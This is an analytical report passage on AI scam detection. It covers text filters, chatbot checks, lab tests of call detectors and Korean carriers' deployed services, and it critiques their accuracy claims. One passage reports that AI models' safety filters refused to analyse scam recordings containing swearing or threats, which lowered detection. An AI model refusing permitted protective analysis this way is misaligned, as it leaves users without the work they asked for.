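Filters therefore need frequent updates. LG Uplus retrains its filter every day on the latest illegal spam. At KT, another South Korean phone company, an earlier system used AI to add new keywords to a blocking list. Asia Business Daily's *KT* reports that the AI-added keywords made up only 5.5% of the list but accounted for 45.9% of the blocks in a trial of about a month. A few recent keywords can evidently account for many of the blocks, at least until spammers change their wording again.

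### What phone companies and apps report

KT has published one of the few false positive rates for a filter in daily use. Yun (2026) reports in *Catching Variant Spam 24 Hours a Day* that the company extended a new AI filter to its standard spam-blocking service on 29 July 2026, after a trial with 800,000 customers. From then until 3 August, KT measured a false positive rate of 0.003% and received no complaints. The total number of blocked messages rose by 3.5%.

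Yun doesn't explain what the 0.003% is a share of, or how KT identified the filter's mistakes. If it is the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocked, it is an excellent result. Among a million texts with 1,000 scams, KT would wrongly block about 30, compared with about 5,000 for Llama 3.3 at the rate in Lu and Butler's test. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the filter makes few mistakes, because people rarely notice when a message they weren't expecting is blocked. KT planned to start notifying customers about blocked messages later in August, which should make mistakes easier to find.

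The figure also leaves out recall, the share of scams that the filter catches. A filter that wrongly blocks 30 messages would have the same false positive rate whether it caught 950 of the 1,000 scams or only 100. The 3.5% increase in blocks doesn't establish recall either, because the old system may have already caught nearly everything, or both systems may have missed a great deal.

KT's target, spam, also differs from a scam filter's. Spam is unwanted bulk messaging, and much of it is advertising. LG Uplus' *AI로 불법 스팸메시지 피해 막는다* (2024) lists gambling, adult content and illegal medicines alongside phishing texts and illegal loans. A filter could do very well on that list by blocking casino adverts while missing every wrong-number text. Some scams are not spam, because the scammer writes to one person at a time.

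Claims of high accuracy are even harder to interpret. LG Uplus reports over 95% for its filter, and Asia Business Daily's *KT Blocks Unwanted Spam Texts with AI* gives 99% for an earlier KT service. Accuracy is the share of all messages classified correctly, so if one message in a thousand is a scam, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate.

LG Uplus has also released a more useful pair of numbers. Asia Business Daily reports that between January, the month before the company introduced its combined filter, and June, blocked messages rose about 1.4-fold and customers' spam reports fell by about 65%. If the total amount of spam stayed the same and customers reported a constant share of what reached them, the extra blocks, 40% of the original number, would equal the 65% fall in missed spam. Recall would then have risen from about 62% to 87%. These assumptions are generous, and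 if spam fell for other reasons, the filter accounts for less of the improvement. Still, a block count is much more informative when the company also measures what gets through.

Most companies publish only how many messages they block. SK Telecom blocked 850 million texts in 2025, 22% more than the year before, according to Digital Today (2026). Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* estimates that British mobile companies block at least 600 million suspected scam messages a year. Jackson (2026) reports that they blocked 97.1 million in January 2026, which would amount to nearly 1.2 billion a year. The higher figure might reflect more scams, better filters or a different way of counting. The trade publication Commsrisk argues that rising block counts are a sign of an unsolved problem, since few of the criminals behind the messages face justice.

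Google's *How Android protects you from scams* (2025) gives a larger figure of over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but according to a footnote, this counts every warning about possible spam as well as every block. Google also commissioned a survey of about 5,000 people in the United States, India and Brazil, in which Android users reported getting fewer scam texts than iPhone users did. Unlike the monthly count, the survey compares people's experiences, but the two groups may differ in how often scammers target them and in what they notice.

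BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* gives the available figure for WhatsApp, which counts accounts deleted in the first half of 2025. Deleting an account may be more valuable than blocking texts one at a time, because it can stop every message the account would have sent. The benefit depends on how many people each account had already reached and how cheaply the scammer could replace it, and Meta's total measures neither.

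### Asking a chatbot

People can also check a suspicious message by pasting it into a chatbot. OpenAI says that people do this with ChatGPT millions of times a month, and that it helped users correctly identify every scam operation described in its 2025 case study. The company's three-to-one ratio of scam checks to uses by scammers, mentioned in the first section, can rise as a scam spreads. One Cambodian network used ChatGPT to write texts that it sent in bulk to American phones, and one such use could prompt thousands of checks.

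The checks may still do a lot of good. People who ask about a message are already suspicious of it, so scams are much more common among these messages than in ordinary traffic. Of the Reddit posts in Topcuoglu and colleagues' collection, 56% were scams and only 9% were clearly clean. When scams are this common, false alarms matter less and missed scams matter more.

In Lu and Butler's test, GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. At that rate, a chatbot asked about 500 scams and 500 honest messages would wrongly call 94 of the scams safe. Even if it called every honest message safe, about one in six of its reassurances would be wrong. A wrong reassurance could be worse than no answer, because it might persuade a doubtful person to go ahead. A chatbot that asks who sent the message, or advises the person to ring the bank on a known number, would be safer than one that gives only a verdict.

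Explanations may also help. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on text scams, describes a prototype called SmishX that gives evidence for its verdicts. Its explanations made people of different ages better at recognising phishing texts. None of this protects people who never become suspicious, and skilled scammers try to avoid raising suspicion.

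### The cost of blocking the wrong message

Filters can mistakenly block texts that people need, such as bank codes, payment alerts and medical reminders. A customer whose bank code is blocked can ask for another, but the filter may block that one too. Someone who never receives a reminder may miss a hospital appointment. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* points out that mobile money services, which let people store and send money by phone, depend on texts for essential operations. If a filter blocks one of these texts, the user may not know whether a payment has arrived.

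The right threshold depends on these costs. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a scam, *L* the expected loss if the filter delivers a scam, and *C* the harm if it blocks an honest message. Blocking does more good than harm when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

In the first section's example, a scammer who just breaks even takes an average of 3 cents per message. If blocking a real bank code causes the customer a dollar's worth of trouble, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is a scam is at least 97%. If the message might be a medical reminder and missing the appointment would cost $50, the probability should be more than 99.9%. A scam with an expected loss of $1 per message would lower the first threshold to 50%.

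A filter can also do something milder than block a message. Google Messages moves suspected spam to a separate folder, where the user can still find it, and shows warnings about more complex scams. If a warning prevents half of the 3-cent loss and a mistaken one causes a cent's worth of annoyance, a warning is worth showing whenever the probability of a scam is above 40%. Warnings therefore suit the doubtful messages that a phone company can't safely block, including many wrong-number texts, but they work only if users heed them.

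## Laboratory tests of detectors that listen to calls

Unlike a filter that blocks texts before anyone reads them, a call detector has to work while the scammer is talking, and the victim may give away a password or transfer money before the detector has enough evidence to warn them. Several experimental detectors are right more than 95% of the time in the laboratory, but those scores depend heavily on which honest calls the researchers used for comparison. Few of the tests measure how early a warning would come.

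### From sound to warning

Most call detectors work in four steps, and a mistake at one step affects the steps after it.

| Step | What the software does | How errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Records the call as it happens | Noise, poor lines, people talking over each other |
| Transcription | Turns the speech into text | Wrong names and numbers, unfamiliar accents |
| Judgement | Scores the conversation so far | Honest calls that resemble scams, scams unlike the training examples |
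| Warning | Alerts the user when the score passes a threshold | Too little evidence, too much delay, a user who doesn't see or believe the alert |

Cho and Seo (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical Phishing Detection*, describe a Korean system designed to be small enough to run on a phone. It transcribes the call with a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software. After every 16 new tokens (words or parts of words), the system scores the whole transcript again from the start of the call. A question about a bank account can therefore count for more if the caller has already claimed to be a prosecutor.

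Some systems skip transcription and classify the audio directly, which could preserve clues such as an aggressive tone. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (Eren, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 YouTube recordings, half of them scams, using seven models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.99 for transcripts and 0.97 for raw audio. With audio, the models missed roughly two more of the 50 scams.

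Most of that gap came from refusals. The models' safety filters rejected some recordings that contained swearing, threats or police impersonation, which are common in scam calls, but were less likely to reject the same words as text. Having a Turkish speaker correct the transcripts made almost no difference. Cho and Seo, however, found that transcription quality mattered a good deal, perhaps because their much smaller models are worse at working out the intended words when a phrase is garbled.

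The Turkish scores are so high that it is hard to compare the models. The scam recordings came from YouTube, where people had posted them as examples of scams, so they may be unusually blatant. Eren and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in sound quality between the recordings may have affected the results.

### Keeping the conversation private

The most accurate general models run on companies' servers, so checking a call with one means sending a private conversation to an outside company. Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits All?*, tested ways of removing personal details from transcripts of real scam and honest calls in Chinese, then gave the edited transcripts to four large language models.

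| What the models received | Recall across the four models |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 94% to 96% |
| Transcript with labels such as "[NAME]" in place of personal details | 92% to 100% |
| Short summary written by a small model | 72% to 78% |
| Counts of each type of personal detail | 6% to 16% |

Replacing names and numbers did little harm to detection, because the models could still detect what the caller was trying to do. Summaries lost some of the pressure and manipulation that reveal a scam. Wang and colleagues report that the labels replaced 100% of the personal details, but they checked this with the same kind of software that had found the details, so the check would miss anything the software had overlooked. A masked transcript can still reveal that somebody is ill or in debt.

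A detector that runs on the phone doesn't have to send the call elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested two small models this way without special training, and they were only 62% to 79% accurate. The best version caught every scam but also flagged about 43% of the honest calls. Fine-tuning can help a lot. In *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters performed about as well as a detector based on GPT-4. But real transcripts were so scarce that the researchers wrote their own scam calls.

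### What SCRIPTMIND's scores mean

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a better source of scams, transcripts of 571 real calls recorded in South Korea between 2015 and 2019. In all of them, the scammer posed as a prosecutor and claimed that the victim's bank accounts had turned up in a criminal case. The scammers followed similar scripts, often asking the same questions in the same order, so the team trained models to recognise the scam and to predict what the scammer would say next.

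The researchers cut the calls into 11,356 excerpts and added the same number of honest ones. The best model was EEVE, a Korean model that also did well in the police tests in the previous section. After fine-tuning, it classified 98% of the test excerpts correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The paper also reports average false positive figures of 0.02 for the fine-tuned models and 0.24 for three commercial models. These figures must be shares of all the excerpts, including the scams, because each model's accuracy, false positive and false negative figures add up to about 1. Half the excerpts were honest, so the share of honest excerpts wrongly flagged is twice the published figure. On average, the fine-tuned models wrongly flagged about 5% of honest excerpts and the commercial models about 48%.

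| Model | Accuracy | Scams missed | Honest excerpts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEVE, fine-tuned | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| EXAONE 2.4B, fine-tuned | 94% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0% | 20% |
| EEVE, without fine-tuning | 71% | 18% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | 0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 0% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning | 50% | 0% | 100% |

(The last two columns double the published figures, which are rounded, so they are approximate.)

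The commercial models missed almost no scams, but they flagged many real police calls as scams. Fine-tuning mainly improved EEVE's ability to distinguish scams from real police calls. EXAONE's result is also encouraging, because a model of that size could run on a phone.

The test was narrow, though, because every honest excerpt came from one scenario, in which a police officer summons someone to a station. Two of the honest calls printed in the paper are from a Sergeant Lee Cheol-soo, who works at Gangnam police station in one and at Gimhae in the other. This suggests the team produced the honest calls from a template, and a model can learn to recognise a template without learning much about what distinguishes honest calls from scams. The test doesn't measure how often EEVE would flag an honest call from a bank, a hospital or a worried relative.

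### What a balanced test hides

Suppose EEVE kept its 98% recall and 2% false positive rate on ordinary phone traffic, and one call in 10,000 was a scam. A million calls would include 100 scams and 999,900 honest calls. The detector would catch 98 of the scams and wrongly flag 19,998 honest calls, so about one flagged call in 205 would be a scam.

In the laboratory, 98% of the same detector's alarms were correct, because half the excerpts were scams. A balanced test is a reasonable way to measure recall, the share of scams detected, since finding 100 scams among everyday calls would take a million calls. But it makes a 2% false positive rate look negligible. At that rate, someone who answers a thousand calls a year would get about 20 false warnings a year and about one correct warning a decade.

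Screening fewer calls would reduce false alarms. If all the scams came from unknown numbers, and those numbers made up a tenth of all calls, a detector that ignored calls from the user's contacts would still catch 98 scams but raise only about 2,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 21 would then be correct. For half the alarms to be correct while the detector still caught 98 scams, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,000 of the honest calls from unknown numbers.

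Most laboratory tests are too small to show that a detector is this reliable. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* honest calls, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 / *n*. The Turkish test had 50 honest calls, so even a perfect score is compatible with a rate of 6%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 honest calls with no false alarms.

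### Honest calls that resemble scams

The choice of honest calls matters as much as their number. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed this in *TeleAntiFraud 2.0*, using artificial Chinese calls based on summaries of real fraud cases. They used software to write scam and honest versions of the same situation, with the same people, opening and early talk of risk. The versions diverge only later, for example when the scammer asks for something sensitive but the honest caller lets the person check through official channels.

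The researchers tested three fairly simple text classifiers on scam calls and three kinds of honest call. All three classifiers perfectly separated the scams from calls on unrelated subjects and from ordinary customer service calls. When the honest calls covered the same situations as the scams, the classifiers' scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.68 on a version of F1 that gives scams and honest calls equal weight. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The classifiers had evidently relied on the subject of the call, which doesn't distinguish a scam from an honest call about the same thing.

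Large models did badly too. Each monthly test set has 600 scams and 300 honest calls, so a detector that flags everything is right 66.7% of the time. Averaged over instructions in Chinese and English, none of the 16 combinations of model and input that Liu and colleagues tested did better. Many flagged nearly every call. A few of the lowest scores look like technical failures, since one model was right only 0.3% of the time, far worse than guessing.

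Some of these calls may not have a clear answer. Ten experts who each reviewed 100 items agreed with the benchmark's labels only 79% of the time on average. The test is also deliberately harder than ordinary phone traffic, in which most honest calls sound nothing like a scam. One of Liu and colleagues' classifiers had a false positive rate of 42% when it worked from automatic transcripts. If 1% of honest calls resembled scams, and a detector wrongly flagged 42% of those and none of the rest, its overall false positive rate would be 0.42%, or about 4,200 false alarms per million honest calls. Many of these would presumably be calls from banks and police officers, which are the riskiest to ignore.

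Artificial scam calls can also differ from artificial honest ones in ways unrelated to fraud. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, tested a detector on English dialogues read by synthetic voices. For comparison, they trained a simple model that used only the length of each call. Three versions of this model combined ranked a random scam call above a random honest one 86% of the time. Call length might be a useful clue in real life, but here it may just reflect how the dialogues were generated.

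### Tests on real recordings

Real recordings of scam calls are scarce because they contain private conversations and evidence of crimes. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) explains that legal and ethical rules restrict their release almost everywhere, so researchers share artificial calls instead.

Cho and Seo had unusually good access to real scam calls. Police and South Korea's internet security agency gave them calls that the public had reported, and Cho and Seo tested their models on 365 other scam recordings from the financial regulator, along with 365 honest calls. One small model, KoBERT, caught 96% of the scams and was right 94% of the time overall, which implies it wrongly flagged 7% to 8% of the honest calls. Another, mBERT, caught only 91% of the scams but was right 95% of the time, which implies a false positive rate below 1%. If that rate were 0.3% and one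 call in 10,000 were a scam, mBERT would catch 91 of the 100 scams in every million calls and raise about 3,000 false alarms.

These results are more convincing than near-perfect scores on artificial calls. For the honest half of the test, however, the researchers could not get enough recordings of real calls from the police or government, so they used difficult examples from their own collection instead. In a separate comparison, they trained another small model with general conversations as its only honest examples. Its accuracy was below 50%, compared with 85% when they trained it with honest calls chosen to resemble scams.

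They also tested KoBERT on a type of scam that was missing from its training data. When trained on calls from fake lenders and banks, it was right 88% of the time on calls from fake officials. But when trained on calls from fake officials, it was right only 55% of the time on calls from fake lenders and banks, barely better than guessing. A different training method raised accuracy on fake lenders and banks to 79% but reduced accuracy on fake officials to 76%. A scammer who uses AI to write a new kind of script could exploit the same weakness.

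### When to warn

A warning in the first few seconds leaves the victim plenty of time to hang up, but it rests on very little evidence. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of scams that the detector has recognised by time *t*, and *m*(*t*) the share of victims who have already paid. If it gives its only warning at time *t*, the share of victims it can warn in time is roughly

*r*(*t*) × [1 − *m*(*t*)].

Suppose a detector recognises 70% of scams after one minute, before anyone has paid, and 95% after ten minutes, when 30% of victims have paid. The early warning reaches 70% of victims in time. The late one reaches 66.5% (95% of the 70% who haven't yet paid), so waiting helps slightly fewer people even though the detector recognises more scams. Waiting could still be the right choice if it removed most of the false alarms.

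Vo and colleagues measured how accuracy improves as a call goes on. Their detector works directly from the sound, gives its first score after 10 seconds and updates it every two seconds. On the artificial English calls, it ranked a random scam above a random honest call 95% of the time after 10 seconds, 98% after 20 seconds and 99.6% after a minute, so the calls must have differed almost from the start. Liu and colleagues' paired calls begin identically, so no detector could tell them apart by their openings alone. The same is true of wrong-number texts. On a larger set of artificial Mandarin calls, Vo and colleagues' detector was right only 71% of the time, even with up to a minute of sound.

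Frequent updates also create more chances for a false alarm. In a three-minute call, this detector would produce 86 scores. If each score for an honest call had a probability *f* of triggering a warning, and the scores were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* scores would be

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* at 0.1% and *n* at 86, that is 8.2%. Successive scores are based on mostly the same speech, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 0.1%. A developer could require several high scores in a row, which would reduce false alarms but delay the warning.

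Vo and colleagues could not measure how long their detector took to react to the fraud itself, because nobody had marked where in each call the fraud began. Lee and colleagues did mark this, by labelling each of the scammer's turns in 5,645 artificial Chinese scam calls. They then tested whether software could warn of a request for personal details or money before the scammer made it. They set the alarm threshold so that no more than 10% of the calls without such a request triggered an alarm.

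In 40 of the test calls, the scammer collected personal details before demanding money. One detector warned of the demand at least one turn ahead in 70% of these calls, and in 75% when it also received labels for the tactics the scammer had used so far. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini gave an early warning in only 18% of them, but in 93% of 27 other calls, in which the scammer demanded money without collecting details first. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that how early a detector warns can depend on the kind of scam.

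The calls averaged only about six scammer turns, so a warning one turn ahead might give the victim just a few seconds. Every call in the test was a scam, so the 10% limit does not cover false alarms on honest calls. To time a warning well, a detector must also identify the stage of the conversation. Kang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, found that open models were poor at this kind of task. On their Korean benchmark, models of all sizes had low accuracy in recognising a dialogue's structure and classifying its topic.

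### Whether people heed the warning

Scammers can prepare victims to dismiss even a correct and timely warning, for instance by producing forged court papers. Kim and colleagues thought predicting the scammer's next move might be more persuasive. If the screen shows that the caller is about to ask about bank accounts, and the caller then does, the victim has a reason to trust the warning.

The researchers tested SCRIPTMIND on 90 adults, in three groups of 30. Everyone listened to the same recording of a caller posing as a prosecutor's investigator and read the transcript on a tablet. One group got no warnings, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third got SCRIPTMIND's predictions throughout. After each of the call's five stages, participants rated the caller from 1 (an investigator) to 7 (a scammer).

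| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning, at stage 4 | SCRIPTMIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller describes a criminal case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. The caller links the victim to it | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. The caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. The caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. The caller threatens a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

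Kim and colleagues conclude that the single warning had no significant effect, because suspicion over the whole call averaged 5.13 with it and 4.73 without it, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But that average includes three stages before the warning. At the last stage, people who had seen the warning scored 1.2 points higher than those who had seen none. If that stage were the only comparison, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about two of every hundred trials. The people who had seen the warning also scored only 0.1 points below the SCRIPTMIND group.

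The trial is reasonable evidence that a warning makes people more suspicious, but weak evidence that repeated, specific warnings work better than a single well-timed one. SCRIPTMIND's group was also more suspicious in the first three stages, but those differences could be due to chance. Its warnings came with the police logo and an alert tone, which may have made them more convincing than the single visual alert. The researchers showed only predictions they judged accurate. A live system would sometimes be wrong, and a scammer could use its mistakes to discredit it.

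Suspicion fell in all three groups as the caller set up the recorded interview, even though the SCRIPTMIND group was still getting warnings. An official-sounding procedure can evidently win back some trust.

The participants knew from the start that the call might be a scam, and those who got no warnings already leaned towards "scammer" after the first stage. A real victim doesn't know this at the start, so a warning could have more effect because it is new information, or less because the victim already trusts the caller. The trial also measured suspicion, not whether people would hang up or refuse to pay. In the ViKing experiment, a third of the people who had heard that scammers were targeting the company still gave away the information.

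Nobody in the SCRIPTMIND trial heard an honest call with a false warning. The trial therefore can't show whether false warnings would make people hang up on a real investigator, or how people would respond to a correct warning after 200 false ones.

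## Call detectors in daily use in South Korea and on Google phones

Samsung and South Korea's three mobile companies, KT, LG Uplus and SK Telecom, offer detectors that listen to phone calls and warn the user during the call. Google offers one on its own phones in 13 countries. These detectors monitor real calls, with scammers and honest callers in their true proportions, so their records could show things that laboratory tests cannot. However, the companies publish few figures, and the best-known figures are easy to misread.

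### How the Korean services work

In February 2026, South Korea's science ministry urged people to use the four services over the Lunar New Year holiday, when it expected scam calls to increase. *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time* (Asia Business Daily) and *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* (Kim) describe what each service offered at the time.

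| Service | What the user has to do | Warnings during a call | Voice checks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's Phone app | Nothing on Galaxy phones with One UI 8.0 or later, where it is on by default | "Suspicious" or "Warning" | None mentioned |
| SK Telecom's A.Dot Phone | Install the app | "Suspicious" or "Dangerous" | Matching against criminals' voices planned |
| KT's Whowho | Install two Android apps; works with any phone company | "Caution" or "Danger" | Criminals' voices and synthetic voices |
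| LG Uplus's ixi-O | Install the app | Pop-up and alert sound | Criminals' voices and synthetic voices |

All four detectors analyse calls on the phone itself, so detection doesn't require sending the conversation to a company's server. Samsung's detector analyses only calls from unknown numbers. The ministry's notice mentions no such limit for the other three.

KT's detector turns speech into text and uses a small language model to look for statements typical of financial fraud, as Mobile World Live's *kt trials voice phishing detection* reported in 2024. In LG Uplus's similar system, one model detects when somebody is speaking, another transcribes the words, and a third decides whether the conversation is a scam. A separate model checks for synthetic speech. According to *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators'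 trade association GSMA, LG Uplus trained the scam-detection model on real scam data from the police and the National Forensic Service, after removing personal details. It also stored the model's numbers at lower precision so that it would run on a phone without slowing the phone down.

With two warning levels, a service can show a milder warning early in a call, while the evidence is still weak, which is useful when the caller could be from a real bank. But the published figures are harder to interpret, because a company can count every mild warning as a detection, even if few of them would persuade anyone to hang up.

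KT released version 3.0 of its detector in November 2026. Cha (2026), in *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다*, reports that this version also checks tone and speaking speed, and gives users the reason it classified a call as dangerous. An explanation might make a warning more convincing, but KT's announcement included no evidence of this and no accuracy figure for the new version.

SK Telecom added call detection in December 2025, according to Financial News' *SKT*. OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026) describes a later feature that also alerts up to ten relatives or friends whom the user has registered. They aren't under pressure from the scammer, so they may believe a warning that the victim dismisses. But a false alarm can now worry them as well as the user, and it tells them about a call the user may have wanted to keep private.

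### Matching known criminals' voices

A phone can also compare a caller's voice with the voices of known scammers. South Korean law treats a voiceprint, a description of a voice that can identify the speaker, as sensitive data. According to Edaily (2026), this meant a company would normally have needed the scammer's consent. The country's privacy regulator and science ministry therefore arranged an exemption under a scheme for testing new technology.

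The news site ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that KT, the regulator and the National Forensic Service spent ten months designing the system. It extracts features that nobody can use to reconstruct the original voice, and compares them with the caller's voice only on the phone itself. KT launched the service on 30 July 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*. The regulator later extended the exemption to LG Uplus and SK Telecom, and in 2026 to Samsung's built-in phone app. By September 2026, the "dangerous voice" feature had produced 5,782 warnings.

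A larger collection of criminals' voices includes more scammers but also creates more chances for a false match. If a phone compared each caller with 1,000 voices, and each comparison had an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching an honest caller, about 0.1% of honest callers would trigger a warning. To keep false matches down as the collection grows, the developers have to require a closer match, which makes the phone more likely to miss real scammers.

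The total of 5,782 warnings suggests that false matches are rare. KT alone analysed about 32 million calls in the second half of 2025. If it checked the caller's voice on all of them, the false positive rate would be below 0.02% even if every warning was wrong. But the total doesn't show how many warnings were right, or how many known scammers the phones missed.

Voice matching can catch a scammer who uses a new script, as long as the police have a recording of that person. It can't catch a new recruit, and a scammer can avoid it by speaking through a synthetic voice. KT and LG Uplus therefore combine it with synthetic-speech detection, but many honest callers use synthetic voices too.

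### What KT's accuracy figures measure

KT has published more about its detector than the other companies have.

| Period | Calls analysed | Reported accuracy | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months, from 22 January 2025 | Not given | 90.3% | 16 billion won in losses prevented |
| First half of 2025 | 14.6 million | 91.6% | 71 billion won in losses prevented |
| All of 2025 | More than 46.8 million | 97.2% in the last quarter | 3,000 scams prevented |

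The 90.3% figure is reported in the most detail. Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* says KT examined 1,528 calls that its detector had flagged as "Caution" or "Danger". Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* quotes a translated report that describes these calls as "verifiable" and puts the accuracy among them at 90.3%. The figure therefore appears to be the share of alerts that were correct among those KT could check, which means about 1,380 were right and 148 were wrong. KT acknowledged that some honest calls about bills and debts had triggered alerts.

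Commsrisk took the claim to mean that the technology identified 90% of actual scams, which would be its recall. But the figure covers only calls the detector flagged, so it can't show how many scams the detector missed. Commsrisk rightly objects that KT didn't say how often the detector flagged legitimate calls. To show this, KT would have had to publish the number of legitimate calls the detector checked and the number it wrongly flagged.

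Even as a measure of precision, the 90.3% depends on what KT accepted as proof. KT said that 392 of the calls came from numbers on a police blacklist or from people impersonating prosecutors or police officers, but it didn't explain how it had confirmed the other 990 or so. If only the 392 counted, precision would be about 26%. Including alerts that KT couldn't check could also change the result. If there had been another 1,528 of these and half had been right, overall precision would have been about 70%.

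The 97.2% is harder to interpret because the ministry's notice doesn't define accuracy. If KT used the same method as before, the share of checked alerts that were wrong fell from nearly 10% to under 3% during 2025. The figure could also mean that the detector classified 97.2% of all calls correctly. In that case, it would have misclassified about 1.3 million of the year's 46.8 million calls, and since scams are rare, nearly all of these errors would have been false alarms.

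That would be a very poor result, because if 3,000 of the calls were scams, a detector that never gave a warning would have been more than 99.99% accurate. KT's 97.2% is therefore much more likely to refer to alerts, which means it can't be compared with the 98% that the best SCRIPTMIND model scored in the laboratory. That 98% was the share of all excerpts, scam and honest, that the model classified correctly.

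### How rare false alarms would have to be

KT's figures for 2025 still give a rough idea of how hard the task is. If the 3,000 prevented scams were the only ones among the 46.8 million calls, about one call in 15,600 (0.0064%) was a scam. The table shows how many false alarms a detector would raise at different false positive rates if it caught all 3,000.

| False positive rate | False alarms in 46.8 million calls | Precision |
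|---|---|---|
| 2% | 936,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 46,800 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 4,680 | 39% |
| 0.0064% | 3,000 | 50% |
| 0.0002% | 94 | 97% |

The first row uses the false positive rate of the best SCRIPTMIND model. A detector would have to be about 300 times less likely than that model to flag an honest call for half its alerts to be right. Such a low rate may be achievable, since KT reports an even lower false positive rate of 0.003% for its text-spam filter, and most calls from friends or restaurants sound nothing like a scam.

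The 0.0064% threshold doesn't depend on how many scams the detector missed. If it caught 3,000 scams and raised 3,000 false alarms, about half its alerts would be right, whether it missed no scams or 7,000. But its recall, the share of scams it caught, would be 100% if it missed none and 30% if it missed 7,000. A company can therefore get good precision figures from its alerts without knowing whether its detector finds most scams.

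Nobody knows how many of KT's 46.8 million calls were scams. A missed scam produces no alert, and someone who recognises a scam and hangs up may never report it. Police recorded 23,360 voice phishing cases in 2025, but that total covers only the scams they learned about and doesn't show which victims had a detector.

Reports made through phones are often incomplete too. Choi (2026) writes in *SKT 에이닷 음성스팸 신고 '1300건'* that the Korea Internet & Security Agency has trouble analysing reported calls when the user hasn't attached a recording. SK Telecom connected its app to the agency's reporting system on 30 September 2026, and the agency received about 1,300 reports of voice spam through the app in the first month. The agency uses these reports to find numbers to block. They would need careful checking before anyone could use them to estimate missed scams, because voice spam includes unwanted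 advertising.

A more direct method would be for police to ask confirmed victims whether they had a detector switched on during the scam call and, if so, whether it warned them. The answers would show how often detectors failed to warn people who were then scammed. They wouldn't show what share of all scam calls detectors catch, because the sample would leave out people who were warned in time.

### Claims about prevented losses

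KT estimated the 16 billion won (about $11 million) in prevented losses by multiplying the 392 confirmed calls by the average loss per voice phishing case in 2024, about 41 million won. This assumes that all 392 people would have lost the average amount without the warning. But the average comes from recorded cases, and many scam calls fail without help from software. If one in ten of these calls would have succeeded, the warnings would have prevented at most 1.6 billion won, and less if some victims ignored them.

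The claim that KT prevented 3,000 scams in 2025 is doubtful for the same reason. An alert alone doesn't show that the victim would have paid or that the warning stopped the payment. It is safer to say that the detector identified about 3,000 calls that KT later counted as real scams.

The reported benefit per call also seems to have fallen during the year. If KT used the 2024 average loss again, its 71 billion won for the first half of 2025 represents about 1,730 scams among 14.6 million calls. That leaves about 1,270 for the second half, among more than twice as many calls. Using the higher average loss from 2025, about 54 million won, gives about 1,320 scams in the first half and 1,680 in the second, but the rate per call still falls by about 40%. Perhaps the newer users received fewer scam calls, or the detector became more cautious and missed more scams while its precision improved. KT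 may also have changed how it counted. We can't tell which without knowing the detector's recall.

LG Uplus's claims are even less clear. GSMA's case study reports a "detection accuracy" of 95% and about 5,500 detections a month, but doesn't specify what the 95% is a share of. If 95% of alerts are correct, about 275 of the 5,500 each month are wrong. If the figure comes from a laboratory test with equal numbers of scam and honest calls, the detector may have wrongly flagged about 5% of the honest calls, a rate far too high for daily use.

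The 95% is unlikely to be the share of live calls that the detector classifies correctly. If it misclassified 5% of calls and nearly all the errors were false alarms, 5,500 alerts would mean that the app analysed only about 110,000 calls a month. That seems very few for one of the country's three mobile companies, though LG Uplus hasn't said how many calls the app analyses.

Another GSMA page, *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, gives different figures for the same service. It reports an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month since November 2024, and more than 5,500 "manipulated voice calls" within a month of the launch of synthetic-voice detection. The two pages' figures may cover different features, or one page may present a single month's total as a monthly average. The manipulated voice calls were not necessarily all scams, because honest businesses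 also use artificial voices.

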